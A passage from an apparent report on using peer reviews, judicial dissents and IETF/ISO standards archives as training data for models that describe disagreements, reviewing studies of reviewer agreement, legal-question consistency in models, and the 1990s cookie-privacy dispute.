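The average gap between two reviewers of the same paper shrank by 9 to 10%. It shrank by more than 40% for papers that the conference chose for talks, and by 7% or less for papers that it rejected or that the authors withdrew. Some reviewers had presumably learned something from the reply. Others may have given way, since area chairs often encourage reviewers to agree. Kargaran and colleagues had no comparison group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

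*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) simulates reviewers who change their ratings as real reviewers with similar starting positions did, but who get no new information about the paper. With the 2025 data, the correlation between two reviews of one paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of chosen papers that belonged in the top 32% by quality fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation defines a paper's quality as what its reviewers' opinions have in common. Authors' replies can correct a reviewer's mistake, so the real process may select papers better than the simulation does, but the ratings alone don't show how often that happens.

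Reviewers also raise unusually low ratings far more often than they lower unusually high ones. In 2025, half of the ratings more than 2.5 points below a paper's other ratings rose, while only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above the others fell. The records contain many answers to objections but probably few challenges to praise, since authors have no reason to dispute it.

Reviewers' first ratings are better evidence of how opinion was divided than their final ones, so a developer should keep both. When a rating rises, the reviewer's comments may explain why. If they don't, teaching a model that the reviewer conceded the point would be risky.

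### The two-committee experiments at NeurIPS

Even the full record of one paper includes reviews from only the people who happened to be assigned to it. NeurIPS has twice measured how much the choice of reviewers matters by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues report the second.

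| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but different reviewers would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Rejections were more dependable, since a paper that one committee rejected in 2021 had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. The 2021 figures also count as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Excluding those, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

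Discussion within each committee barely increased agreement between the two committees, with the correlation between their average ratings rising from 0.575 to 0.586. In 24 cases, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. A model given only one committee's record of such a case could reasonably report that the experts agreed.

After the 2021 conference, area chairs and senior chairs could read the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. The organisers received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. In some cases, the committees really did disagree about how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found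 a flaw that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The confidential marks on the area chairs' forms support the idea that many cases were close. If decisions that the chair was willing to change are counted as compatible with the other committee's, the rate of disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

An account of a dispute should distinguish these cases. Reviewers of a borderline paper may not hold opposed positions, and a missed error is a factual matter that the second committee could have settled by pointing out the error. Only the differences over value, and some of those over how serious a limitation was, look like live disagreements.

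Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a rating reflects the individual reviewer. They modelled the rating that reviewer $j$ gives to paper $i$ as

$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\epsilon_{ij},$$

where $f_i$ is the part of the judgment that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once one removes general generosity, the shared part makes up 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or about half. Cortes and Lawrence find this unsurprising, because reviewers judge novelty, which is partly a matter of taste, as well as rigour.

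ICLR has not run such an experiment, but *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used ICLR's public reviews from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees would reach different decisions on 20 to 25% of papers. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because it uses final ratings and so treats agreement that arose in discussion as a sign of the paper's quality. A version of the method also gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, when the true figure was 26.6%.

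More agreement among reviewers would not necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. *APRES* (2026) reports that AI-written reviews agree with one another more than human committees do. That does not necessarily make them better reviews.

### RevCI and finding contradictions

A model has to find a conflict between reviews before it can report it, and the two conflicting sentences may be pages apart. *When Reviews Disagree* (Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces RevCI, a dataset for testing this. It contains 800 pairs of reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, 352 of which have at least one contradiction. Six doctoral students in machine learning marked the conflicting passages, explained each conflict and rated its intensity. Their main test for a contradiction was whether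 the two statements were very unlikely to both be true.

| Intensity | One reviewer | The other reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | The section on the techniques is somewhat confusing | The paper is clearly written |
| 2, moderate | The novelty is limited, as the method applies a known technique | The paper appears to be the first to solve this problem |
| 3, strong | The paper is clearly written | The presentation of the measure is overly confusing |

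It can be hard to judge whether two reviewers contradict each other. In one pair of reviews, the first reviewer suspected that a system called MemoryGAN had mostly stored its training data, in which case its high score did not show that it could generalise. The second thought the system had opened a new direction and deserved further work. The annotators settled on a moderate contradiction, but both reviewers could easily be right. A good account would separate the first reviewer's mainly factual doubt from the second's judgment of the system's promise.

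Kumar and colleagues also built IMPACT, a system for the same task. One language model looks for possible conflicts on one aspect at a time, such as novelty or clarity, and two others independently rate how intense each conflict is. If their ratings differ, the two models debate for several rounds without changing them, a rule meant to prevent early agreement. Another model then picks one of the two ratings, and the system drops any possible conflict rated zero.

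IMPACT missed 19% of the review pairs that contained a contradiction and wrongly flagged 16% of those that did not. GPT-5.2 alone missed 29% and wrongly flagged 30%. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, TIDE, on IMPACT's output for about 2,000 other review pairs. TIDE missed 38% and wrongly flagged 30%, which makes it too unreliable to use unchecked. But it did better when its training examples included the intensity ratings and the reasons for them than when they had only the conflicting passages, which is slight evidence that explanations of a conflict help a model learn to spot one.

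The system shows the area chair both conflicting passages and leaves the decision to the chair. The dataset probably contains too few subtle disagreements, though, because another language model, used to find contradictions, chose which pairs the annotators would see.

### Automatic meta-reviews

Other researchers want models to draft the meta-review itself, which is closer to writing an account of a dispute. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) first had a model extract each reviewer's opinions and sort them by aspect. Reviewers gave both favourable and unfavourable opinions about novelty in 54% of papers, and about soundness in 42%.

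When opinions conflict, GPT-4o-mini scores each for how specific, reasonable, well justified and academically plausible it is. Opinions that score at least half the maximum keep their full weight, and the system reduces the weight of the rest. Under the published formula, even the weakest opinion on an aspect keeps half its weight, though the system then lowers it further if the review as a whole is poor. A language model then writes the meta-review from the weighted opinions.

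Two people rated the results for 104 papers on a scale of 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues' system scored 4.56 for recognising disagreement, compared with 3.64 for the best alternative, and 4.21 for resolving it well, compared with 3.08. So the system does more than blend the reviews, but its purpose is still to settle the conflict, and the raters rewarded it for doing so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it could underemphasise dissenting opinions that point to important flaws. The scoring model rates how well a reviewer argues, with no independent check on whether the reviewer is right, so a detailed objection based on a misreading could outweigh a correct one-line objection.

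An earlier system, described in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025), goes further toward a single view. A model read the reviews one at a time and compared each with its summary so far. When it found a conflict, it rewrote the summary until the conflict was gone or it reached a limit on attempts. The stated aim was to combine conflicting points into "a unified position". The resulting text was usually closer in wording to the meta-reviews that area chairs had written, with a gain of up to 13% on one measure. This may be useful to a chair who must reach a decision, but it would be poor training for reporting disputes honestly, because the model would learn to replace them with a consensus.

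Chen and colleagues also looked for biases in models that write meta-reviews. In a test on 50 papers, the first review had more influence on GPT-4o's verdict than on the human committee's, with coefficients of 0.255 and 0.193. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to shuffle the reviews in training data, especially as OpenReview lists the most recent review first and late reviewers at ICLR are slightly more generous. Chen and colleagues have weaker evidence for their other finding, that models side too readily with the majority. They measure how often the real decision also followed the majority when the model did, so human committees automatically get a perfect score because their decision is the real decision.

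### Weaknesses of the source

Nearly all of this material comes from machine learning, and ICLR and NeurIPS supply most of Re². The disputes are about whether an experiment has the right comparisons or an idea is new enough. A model might learn from them how to connect an objection to its answer and then apply that skill to a dispute about, say, the minimum wage, but none of these studies tested this. The selection of papers is also uneven. In 2021, NeurIPS kept the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them. At ICLR in 2025, authors withdrew a quarter of the reviewed papers, including 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth. Those disputes end without a decision, and a withdrawal alone doesn't show whether the authors accepted the criticism.

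Reviewers can also misread a paper, and their confidence scores are only a modest guide to when this has happened. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that ICLR reviewers in 2025 who called themselves confident agreed with each other slightly more than the others did, with a correlation between two reviews of about 0.20 compared with 0.16. Authors' replies are often the best place to find claims that a reviewer misunderstood something, but authors have an interest in making them.

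Politeness makes some conflicts hard to see. One reviewer in RevCI called a paper's evaluation "a good start", which the annotators, after some hesitation, took as mild criticism. The annotators' agreement was 0.72 for strong contradictions but only 0.47 for mild ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Giving a model the ratings along with the text should help, since a courteous review with a rating of 3 is still a recommendation to reject. But by 2025 about six in ten ICLR ratings were a 5 or a 6. A 5 and a 6 fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold, although the reviewers who gave them may hardly disagree.

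Conferences also have few reviewers per paper, so their ratings are a limited guide to opinion in the wider field. Papers submitted to ICLR 2027 had about three reviews each by early November 2026, down from about four in earlier years. A two-to-one split among three reviewers is weak evidence that two thirds of specialists hold the majority view, so developers should be wary of turning it into a soft label, a training target that gives the vote distribution.

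Finally, an area chair has to reach a verdict on each paper, with limited places, and explain it in the meta-review. That verdict is about whether the conference should publish the paper, not whether its claims are true. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' ratings of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014 and those papers' citations seven years later. A developer who uses meta-reviews as example answers will therefore teach the model to justify a decision. The reviews and replies are better material for an account of the dispute. The account should record that the decision closed the dispute and note any reviewer who still objected at that point.

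## Using dissenting judicial opinions

Courts often publish a dissenting judge's objections alongside the decision, and lawyers may still be reading them decades later. When a conference accepts a paper over a reviewer's objections, the printed version leaves those objections out.

### How separate opinions work

In the United States, three judges usually hear a case in a federal court of appeals, and nine justices sit on the Supreme Court. They vote on which side should win. One judge in the majority then writes the majority opinion, which the others in the majority can join. A judge who supports the result but has different or additional reasons may write a concurring opinion. A judge who would have decided the case the other way may write a dissenting opinion, or dissent.

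Only the majority's holding, the rule the court relied on to decide the case, binds lower courts in the same system. Other remarks in the majority opinion are not part of the holding. The holding binds because a majority of the judges adopted it. A dissent has the support only of the judges who signed it, so no court has to follow it, but lawyers can cite it for its reasoning.

Concurrences are harder to classify. In *United States v. Haymond* (2019), five justices agreed that a mandatory return to prison for some offenders was unconstitutional, but only four of them agreed on why. In such cases, lower courts look for the narrowest reasoning that supports the result, so they have generally followed the fifth justice, Stephen Breyer, whose concurrence nobody else joined. Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* (1952), a case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills, gained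 influence slowly. It sorted presidential powers into three categories, and courts now use that scheme more than the majority opinion.

### What the format offers a trainer

The opinions in a case address the same events and usually the same legal question, though each judge may stress different facts. This is an advantage over talk pages, where people often fail to address each other's arguments. Split decisions are also plentiful. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) estimates that federal appeals courts have issued about 13,000 moderately long two-to-one decisions since 1950, excluding disputes under state law. All of them are in the public domain.

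Judges normally circulate drafts before publication, so each side can answer the other directly. In a 2004 case about whether a second trial was necessary, for example, the Missouri Supreme Court wrote that the dissent "would cling to the inefficient and wasteful need for a second trial". A model could learn from such replies which objection an argument answers. But the dissenting judge is unlikely to have described the position that way, so a developer should take each position from its own author's opinion and use the replies only to connect the positions.

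The vote is exact, unlike the rough consensus a Wikipedia editor finds in a thread. But judges vote only on who wins, and those who vote together may have different reasons, as in *Haymond*. The vote is also a limited guide to opinion in the wider field, like the ratings from a paper's few reviewers.

### Confident statements of what the law is not

A dissenting judge who thinks the majority has misread a statute will often write "the statute requires notice" without marking this as a personal view. That sentence looks the same as a statement of law in a majority opinion. If a developer cuts opinions into short passages for training, the heading that identifies the dissent may end up in a different passage, and the model may learn the losing position as the rule.

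Dissents can also mislead readers about the majority's position. A judge who wants to show that a ruling is dangerous has a reason to describe it as broadly as possible. But such descriptions are sometimes accurate. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), the Supreme Court required the federal government to recognise same-sex marriages that were valid under state law. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in his dissent that the majority's reasoning would also invalidate state bans on such marriages. Within six months, a federal judge cited the warning when striking down Utah's ban.

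### Betts and Gideon

In the early 1940s, a Maryland court tried a man named Smith Betts for robbery. He could not afford a lawyer and asked the judge to appoint one, but the county appointed lawyers only in murder and rape cases. Betts defended himself and received eight years in prison. In June 1942 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. According to the majority opinion in *Betts v. Brady*, the Constitution required states to provide a lawyer in a serious criminal trial only if that particular trial would be unfair without one.

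Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. He argued that the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits what states can do to people, extended the Sixth Amendment's right to a lawyer to state courts. He conceded that a majority of the Court had never accepted this view. He also argued that Betts should win under the majority's own approach, because it was unfair to try a poor man for a serious crime without a lawyer.

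On March 18, 1963, the Court overruled *Betts* in *Gideon v. Wainwright*. Clarence Earl Gideon, whom Florida had convicted of breaking into a poolroom, had also asked for a lawyer and been refused one. All nine justices voted for him, and Black wrote the majority opinion.

In 1950, an honest answer to whether a state must provide a lawyer for a poor person on trial for a felony would have been that the law required one only in some circumstances, and that three justices had dissented from that rule in *Betts v. Brady*. Today the answer is yes. A developer who labels majority opinions "law" and dissents "not law" will therefore mislabel both opinions in *Betts*, because the majority's rule has not been the law for more than sixty years. Each label needs a date and a link to any later decision that changed the position's legal status.

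Even the date can be less clear than it looks. Justice John Harlan wrote in a concurrence in *Gideon* that he had found no case since 1950 in which the Court had applied the *Betts* test and decided that a lawyer was unnecessary. The old rule had been weakening for years before the Court formally abandoned it. The Court accepted Black's conclusion, but it has never adopted the larger theory he later developed, that the Fourteenth Amendment applies the whole Bill of Rights to the states.

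*Gideon* is famous partly because such reversals are unusual, and most dissents never become law. A majority position can also become a dissenting one. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court used an "undue burden" test to decide which restrictions on abortion were constitutional. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, and the three justices who defended it dissented.

### The paired-opinion study

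In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (October 2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues introduced a dataset of 489 Supreme Court cases from December 2005 to June 2025, each with exactly one majority opinion and one dissent. They tested models on 110 of these cases, selecting the five latest majority opinions and five latest dissents by each of eleven justices. Each test case has a yes-or-no question that its two opinions answer differently.

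Three annotators with legal training read both opinions and answered fourteen questions about the reasoning in each. The questions included whether the author interpreted laws by their text or by their purpose, and whether the author applied rules strictly or considered the consequences. The annotators could also answer "hard to say". On average, two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, which is only moderate agreement.

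In the first task, ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered the same fourteen questions. They agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Every model's answers were closer to the annotators' when it read the two opinions together than when it read each alone. This is partly because the annotators had also read them together, but the result is still some reason to keep the pair together in training data. The models also chose "hard to say" more often on the questions that had divided the annotators.

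In the second task, a model had to predict how an unnamed justice had answered the case's main question. It received the facts and a numerical profile of the justice's approach, which the researchers had built from the model's own answers about the justice's earlier opinions. In a comparison condition without the profile, the prompt was identical for the justice who wrote the majority opinion and the justice who wrote the dissent, so a model could be right about only one of them.

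| Correct predictions, average of ten models | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the majority opinion | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| Author of the dissent | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Both | 50.0% | 61.7% |

So without a profile, the models gave the Court's answer in about 100 of the 110 cases. Zheng and colleagues think the models mostly remembered the outcomes, and that seems likely. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model specifically to forecast the Supreme Court, and it predicted only 82% of outcomes in a recent term, even though the Court's terms normally include unanimous cases as well as split ones.

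The profiles improved accuracy, and not only by capturing party politics. Without the dimension closest to ordinary conservatism and liberalism, they still raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the full profile. But even with a profile, the models were wrong about the dissenting justice more often than they were right. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model overall, got 53% of the dissenters and 89% of the majority authors right.

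Zheng and colleagues did not train the models on the opinions or ask them to describe a dispute. A model that can't predict a dissent may still summarise one well when it has the text. Remembering the outcome is also useful, since most people who ask about a case want to know what the court decided. The result is a concern for questions about who disagreed, because a model that readily produces the court's answer might attribute it to a judge who rejected it.

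### How models answer questions that split judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tried to stop models from relying on memory. They took 500 federal appeals with a two-to-one vote and had OpenAI's o1 model summarise each one in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. The summaries changed the names of people and companies and gave no hint of who had won. They then asked three models 20 times about each case which side should win, using the setting that minimises random variation.

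| Model | Questions on which it named different winners | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers contradicted each other because they gave the arguments different weight. Someone who asked only once would have received a competent argument for one side and no sign that the next answer might favour the other.

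Claude 3.5's answers were more consistent but not much better as a guide to the dispute. It named the same winner every time on 89% of the questions, although a judge had dissented in every case. A developer can't treat a model's consistency as evidence that a legal question is settled.

Agreement near 50% is understandable, since experienced judges had disagreed and the summaries were meant to make both sides equally strong. But it suggests that the majority's verdict alone would be a poor training target. The model would have to learn which side won from arguments that barely distinguish the winner, and it could do that most easily by memorising cases.

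The models agreed with one another 70 to 79% of the time, much more often than they agreed with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favored one side, or that the models had similar training. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers asked eight models about the issues in 32 Supreme Court cases and found that the models' political leanings followed those of public training collections but did not closely match the opinions of survey respondents. However, only two of the eight models had definitely trained on the collection they were compared with.

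The instability may depend on the prompt. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on Supreme Court cases, bills and survey questions, and found that a typical model almost always repeated its answer. For bills, they asked only for a vote, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had asked for step-by-step reasoning, which gives a model more chances to diverge between runs. Newer models may also be steadier than those in the table, which date from 2024. But according to *Silicon Formalism* (2026), experiments by Choi found that answers to legal questions depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and differ substantially between models.

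### Confusing a dissent with the holding

In January 2023, Romoser's *No, Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not dissent in Obergefell* reported how ChatGPT had answered 50 questions about the Supreme Court from the news site SCOTUSblog. ChatGPT answered 21 correctly. When asked for three notable opinions by Justice Ginsburg, it included a dissent in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that established a right to same-sex marriage, and said she had argued that the Court should leave the issue to the states. Ginsburg was in the majority, and ChatGPT had attributed the real dissenters' argument to her. It also described Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* as the majority opinion.

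Neither mistake recurred when SCOTUSblog's *ChatGPT and the Supreme Court, two years later* repeated the test in March 2025. OpenAI's o1 answered 45 questions correctly, o3-mini 36 and GPT-4o 29. GPT-4o also invented a quotation from Chief Justice Roberts about cameras in the courtroom. The test has too few questions about separate opinions to show how often models get those opinions wrong, and OpenAI has since replaced all three models.

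Lawyers often use specialised tools that search a legal database before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested three of them on 202 questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false or misleading answers to more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for a third. The researchers did not count dissents separately, but several of the errors resemble mistaking a dissent for the court's ruling. Westlaw's tool reported a defendant's promise as the court's view, and Lexis+ AI presented an old rule as current law while citing the decision that had overturned it.

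Westlaw's tool also stated as law that a federal policy on broadcasting "fleeting expletives" was arbitrary and capricious, although the Supreme Court had held in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that it was not. Four justices dissented, and Breyer argued in his dissent that the policy was arbitrary and capricious. The appeals court that the Supreme Court reversed had also taken that view, so the tool's error may not have come from the dissent.

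These were early versions, and nobody appears to have published a test of how often current tools present a dissent as the holding. Recent evidence on related problems is not very reassuring. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes how tools that search a database have shifted from inventing sources to citing real ones that are out of date or lack the necessary authority.

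Checking that a citation exists would not catch a dissent presented as controlling law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) lists this among the mistakes that common scores can miss, because the source is real and relevant. The paper proposes checking each important claim against its source's jurisdiction, the source's status and the date of the question. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the method on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so the trial shows how the scoring would work but not how often models fail. Under their proposal, a model may still argue from a dissent if it states the current law and labels the argument as an argument.

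Explaining to a model how majority, concurring and dissenting opinions differ may help. The nonprofit Free Law Project (2025) was building a tool to detect when one decision overrules another, and got better results after it revised its instructions to include this explanation. It also made several other changes, including clearer definitions and step-by-step reasoning, so its account doesn't establish how much the explanation contributed.

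### Weaknesses of the source

Courts of appeal hear an unusual selection of disputes. People tend to settle or drop cases with an obvious answer, and the Supreme Court chooses most of its own cases, often because lower courts have disagreed. A model trained only on split decisions might learn to predict that judges will divide over everything. Some models already predict too much division. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) used four models to forecast every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models too often predicted a split along ideological lines, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court then resolved on narrow, technical grounds. Training data should therefore include unanimous decisions too.

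Unanimity can also be misleading. Writing a dissent takes time and can annoy colleagues, so a judge may go along with a decision that seems wrong but unimportant. In the federal courts of appeals, only a few percent of decisions have a dissent. Published dissents were also uncommon in the Supreme Court before the 1940s, although private records from that time show justices disagreeing when they met to vote.

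Many countries have no published dissents to collect. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment and keeps its votes secret, and French courts do not publish dissents. Germany has allowed dissents in its Constitutional Court since the early 1970s, but not in its ordinary courts. The European Court of Human Rights publishes separate opinions, and researchers have used its split votes to test models. A collection that relies on published dissents will contain mostly American and other common-law disputes, and a model trained on it might wrongly learn that French judges never disagree.

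Judges may also have strategic reasons to dissent or to stay silent. A judge can threaten a dissent to get the majority to soften its opinion, then drop it when the wording changes, which leaves no public trace of the disagreement. Others write to persuade a higher court to take the case, or to persuade legislators. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter had waited too long to sue over unequal pay. Justice Ginsburg's dissent urged Congress to change the law, and Congress did so in 2009. The court's records still show a five-to-four loss for Ledbetter, so a developer who checks only later court decisions could miss that the rule has changed.

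## Using the archives of standards bodies

Standards bodies write the technical rules that let products from different companies work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the rules for the internet, keeps a public archive of the arguments behind them. The IETF tries to avoid settling disputes by vote, so anyone who wants to know how one ended has to read the arguments.

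### How the IETF decides

The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone may join a working group's mailing list, and by custom people speak for themselves, not their employers. A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, a document that expires after six months unless someone revises it or the IETF takes it further. The group argues about the draft, mostly by email, and the authors revise it. When a chair thinks the group broadly agrees, the chair issues a last call for comments. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which oversees the working groups, then issues a last call to the whole IETF. If the IESG approves the text, the IETF publishes it as an RFC, short for "request for comments". An RFC never changes, though a later one can replace it. Anyone who thinks a chair misjudged the outcome can appeal.

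IETF chairs look for "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014; RFC 7282) explains that a group must address every technical objection but need not accommodate every one. Suppose someone objects that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. Others agree that Y is more elegant but reply that they already have a lot of code similar to X and that an untested design is riskier. If the chair judges that the group has truly considered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector is still unhappy.

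Rough consensus depends on whether objections have been answered, not on how many people support each side. Resnick imagines 100 people supporting a protocol while a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no rough consensus. In another example, a handful of experts choose a well-understood algorithm after answering a colleague who prefers a newer one. The colleague then recruits a hundred people, some of them from a sales department, to post messages supporting the newer algorithm. If they have nothing to add when the chair questions them, the chair can still declare rough consensus for the well-understood one. Wikipedia has a similar rule that the editors who close discussions should judge reasons rather than count votes.

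At meetings, a chair sometimes asks the supporters of each option to hum. According to Resnick, the hum should only help the chair decide where to start the discussion. Resnick also warns chairs not to mistake surrender for agreement. Someone who says "I can live with it" has withdrawn their objection, but someone who says "Forget it, do what you want" has not. Two people who agree to stop objecting to each other's proposals leave two problems unsolved. A developer who labels threads would need to make the same distinctions.

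The chair's declaration may be the most useful message in a thread. Resnick wants chairs to name the remaining objection and the person who raised it, say that the group has answered it, and ask whether anyone has a different one. A model trained on such a declaration would see both the losing position and the decision to close the issue. But Resnick wrote the RFC partly because chairs were treating hums as votes, so many declarations probably contain much less.

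People in the IETF also disagree about what rough consensus means. Under its formal guidelines from the 1990s, the "dominant view" of the group should prevail, and 51% is not enough. RFC 7282 openly departs from the idea that percentages can determine consensus. While it was still a draft, a reviewer objected in *Review of* (2013) that it changed IETF practice instead of clarifying it. Flater notes in *Measuring social consensus* (2024) that RFC 7282 is only informational and does not overrule the guidelines. A model should therefore not assume that two chairs who declared rough consensus applied the same test.

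### Bodies that vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) similarly defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Under the rules that Flater quotes, a committee's leaders judge whether consensus exists, and they must try to resolve sustained opposition but need not succeed.

ISO also holds formal ballots in which each national standards body has one vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO does not count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical reasons. If only participating members vote and they split 14 to 6, the draft fails because 30% of the votes are against it. If two of the six gave no technical reasons,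 the count becomes 14 to 4 and the draft passes.

| | IETF | ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of support | Messages in favour, with no official count | Votes by country |
| Evidence of objections | Emails and the replies to them, meeting minutes, comments on drafts | Written comments that countries submit with their votes, and the committee's responses |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Mostly committee members |

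An ISO ballot gives a developer an exact vote distribution, but each country's single vote may hide disagreement within that country. Flater cites a study by Andersson and colleagues of a Swedish committee that worked on ISO's information security standards. Most of the committee's participants were silent and passive, and a small active group decided when resistance to a proposal was too strong.

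### The cookie dispute

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website asks a browser to store and send back on later visits. Netscape added cookies to its browser in 1994, and shopping sites came to use them to keep track of what was in a customer's basket. In December 1995, the IETF working group on HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, formed a small subgroup to standardise such mechanisms. David Kristol, an engineer at Bell Labs, led it.

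Koen Holtman, a member of the subgroup, noticed a privacy problem. A page on a news site may include an advertisement from another company's server, which can set its own cookie. If that company supplies advertisements to many sites, it can use the cookie to track a browser across them. The subgroup's draft of February 1996 required browsers to reject these third-party cookies unless the user had chosen to allow them.

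During the IESG's last call that August, Paul Grand objected that the rule would hurt commerce on the web. Kristol replied that users should give informed consent. Harald Alvestrand, an IESG member, could not see how losing the ability to track users would significantly hurt the services Grand had in mind. The IESG pressed for somewhat stricter privacy wording and then approved the text, which became RFC 2109 in February 1997.

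The bigger argument began after publication. Dwight Merriman of the advertising company DoubleClick conceded that privacy mattered, but wrote that 99% of people would never change the setting, so rejecting third-party cookies by default was practically a ban. Yaron Goland of Microsoft feared for small sites that depended on advertising. Defenders of the rule answered that it affected only business models that relied on tracking, and that companies could still show advertisements. Some people pointed out that sites could share information about users by other means. After 69 messages in seven days, the working group's chair, Larry Masinter, called for an end to the discussion because it was distracting people from other work. He invited the rule's opponents to draft an alternative.

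Dan Jaye proposed that auditors certify how companies used their cookies, so that people could set their browsers to accept cookies for uses they approved. The group liked parts of this idea but did not make it a condition of the standard. By August 1997, people were repeating themselves. Kristol took the privacy rules out of the draft so that the group could agree on the technical parts, and put them back in February 1998. Nobody commented, although he tried to provoke a response. The revised standard, RFC 2965, appeared in October 2000 with its privacy rules largely unchanged.

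Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on by default anyway, though Netscape added a setting to turn them off. In 2011, the IETF replaced RFC 2965 with RFC 6265, which mostly describes how browsers already handled cookies and lets browser makers choose their own policy on third-party cookies.

### What a model could learn from the archive

RFC 2109 contains the rule on third-party cookies and a short privacy argument for it. A model trained on that text alone could easily give someone in 1998 the false answer that browsers rejected third-party cookies by default. The text also contains no evidence that advertisers had objected or that anyone had answered them.

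A model could use the objections and replies on the mailing list to separate the factual questions from the question of values. The factual questions were how many people would change the default and how much advertising revenue depended on tracking. Whether a company should need permission to track someone across the web was mostly a question of values. Even the factual questions were hard to answer. In 2001, the company WebSideStory reported that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in more than a billion page views. This fits Merriman's prediction that people would leave the default alone, but it does not show that they approved of tracking, since many probably did not know that cookies existed.

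The archive is weaker evidence of what happened next. People on the list said in 1997 that neither Microsoft nor Netscape would implement the revised standard, but a developer would have to check the browsers to find out whether this was true. An honest account of the dispute should include both that the IETF twice closed the matter in favour of the privacy rule and that the main browser makers ignored the rule.

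### Measuring consensus

Flater proposes treating consensus as a quantity that a group can measure by voting. With $V_Y$ votes in favour and $V_N$ against, the measure is

$$p=\frac{V_Y}{V_Y+V_N}.$$

The group sets a threshold $T$ above one half and a minimum number of votes. If enough people vote, there is a consensus in favour when the share of yes votes, $p$, is at least $T$, and a consensus against when $p$ is at most $1-T$. A share in between is evidence that there is no consensus. If too few people vote, the result is null. With a threshold of two thirds and a minimum of 20 votes, a result of 60 to 40 is evidence of no consensus, while 3 to 0 is null. This distinction could help in labelling deliberation records, because a question that divided a group is different from one that hardly anyone discussed.

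But the measure leaves out people's reasons. In Resnick's congestion example, a vote of 100 to 5 gives a $p$ of about 95%, even though nobody has answered a potentially fatal objection. Flater's case for counting is strongest where cooperation has broken down, because a count can convince the losing side that it has little support when a chair's personal judgment might not.

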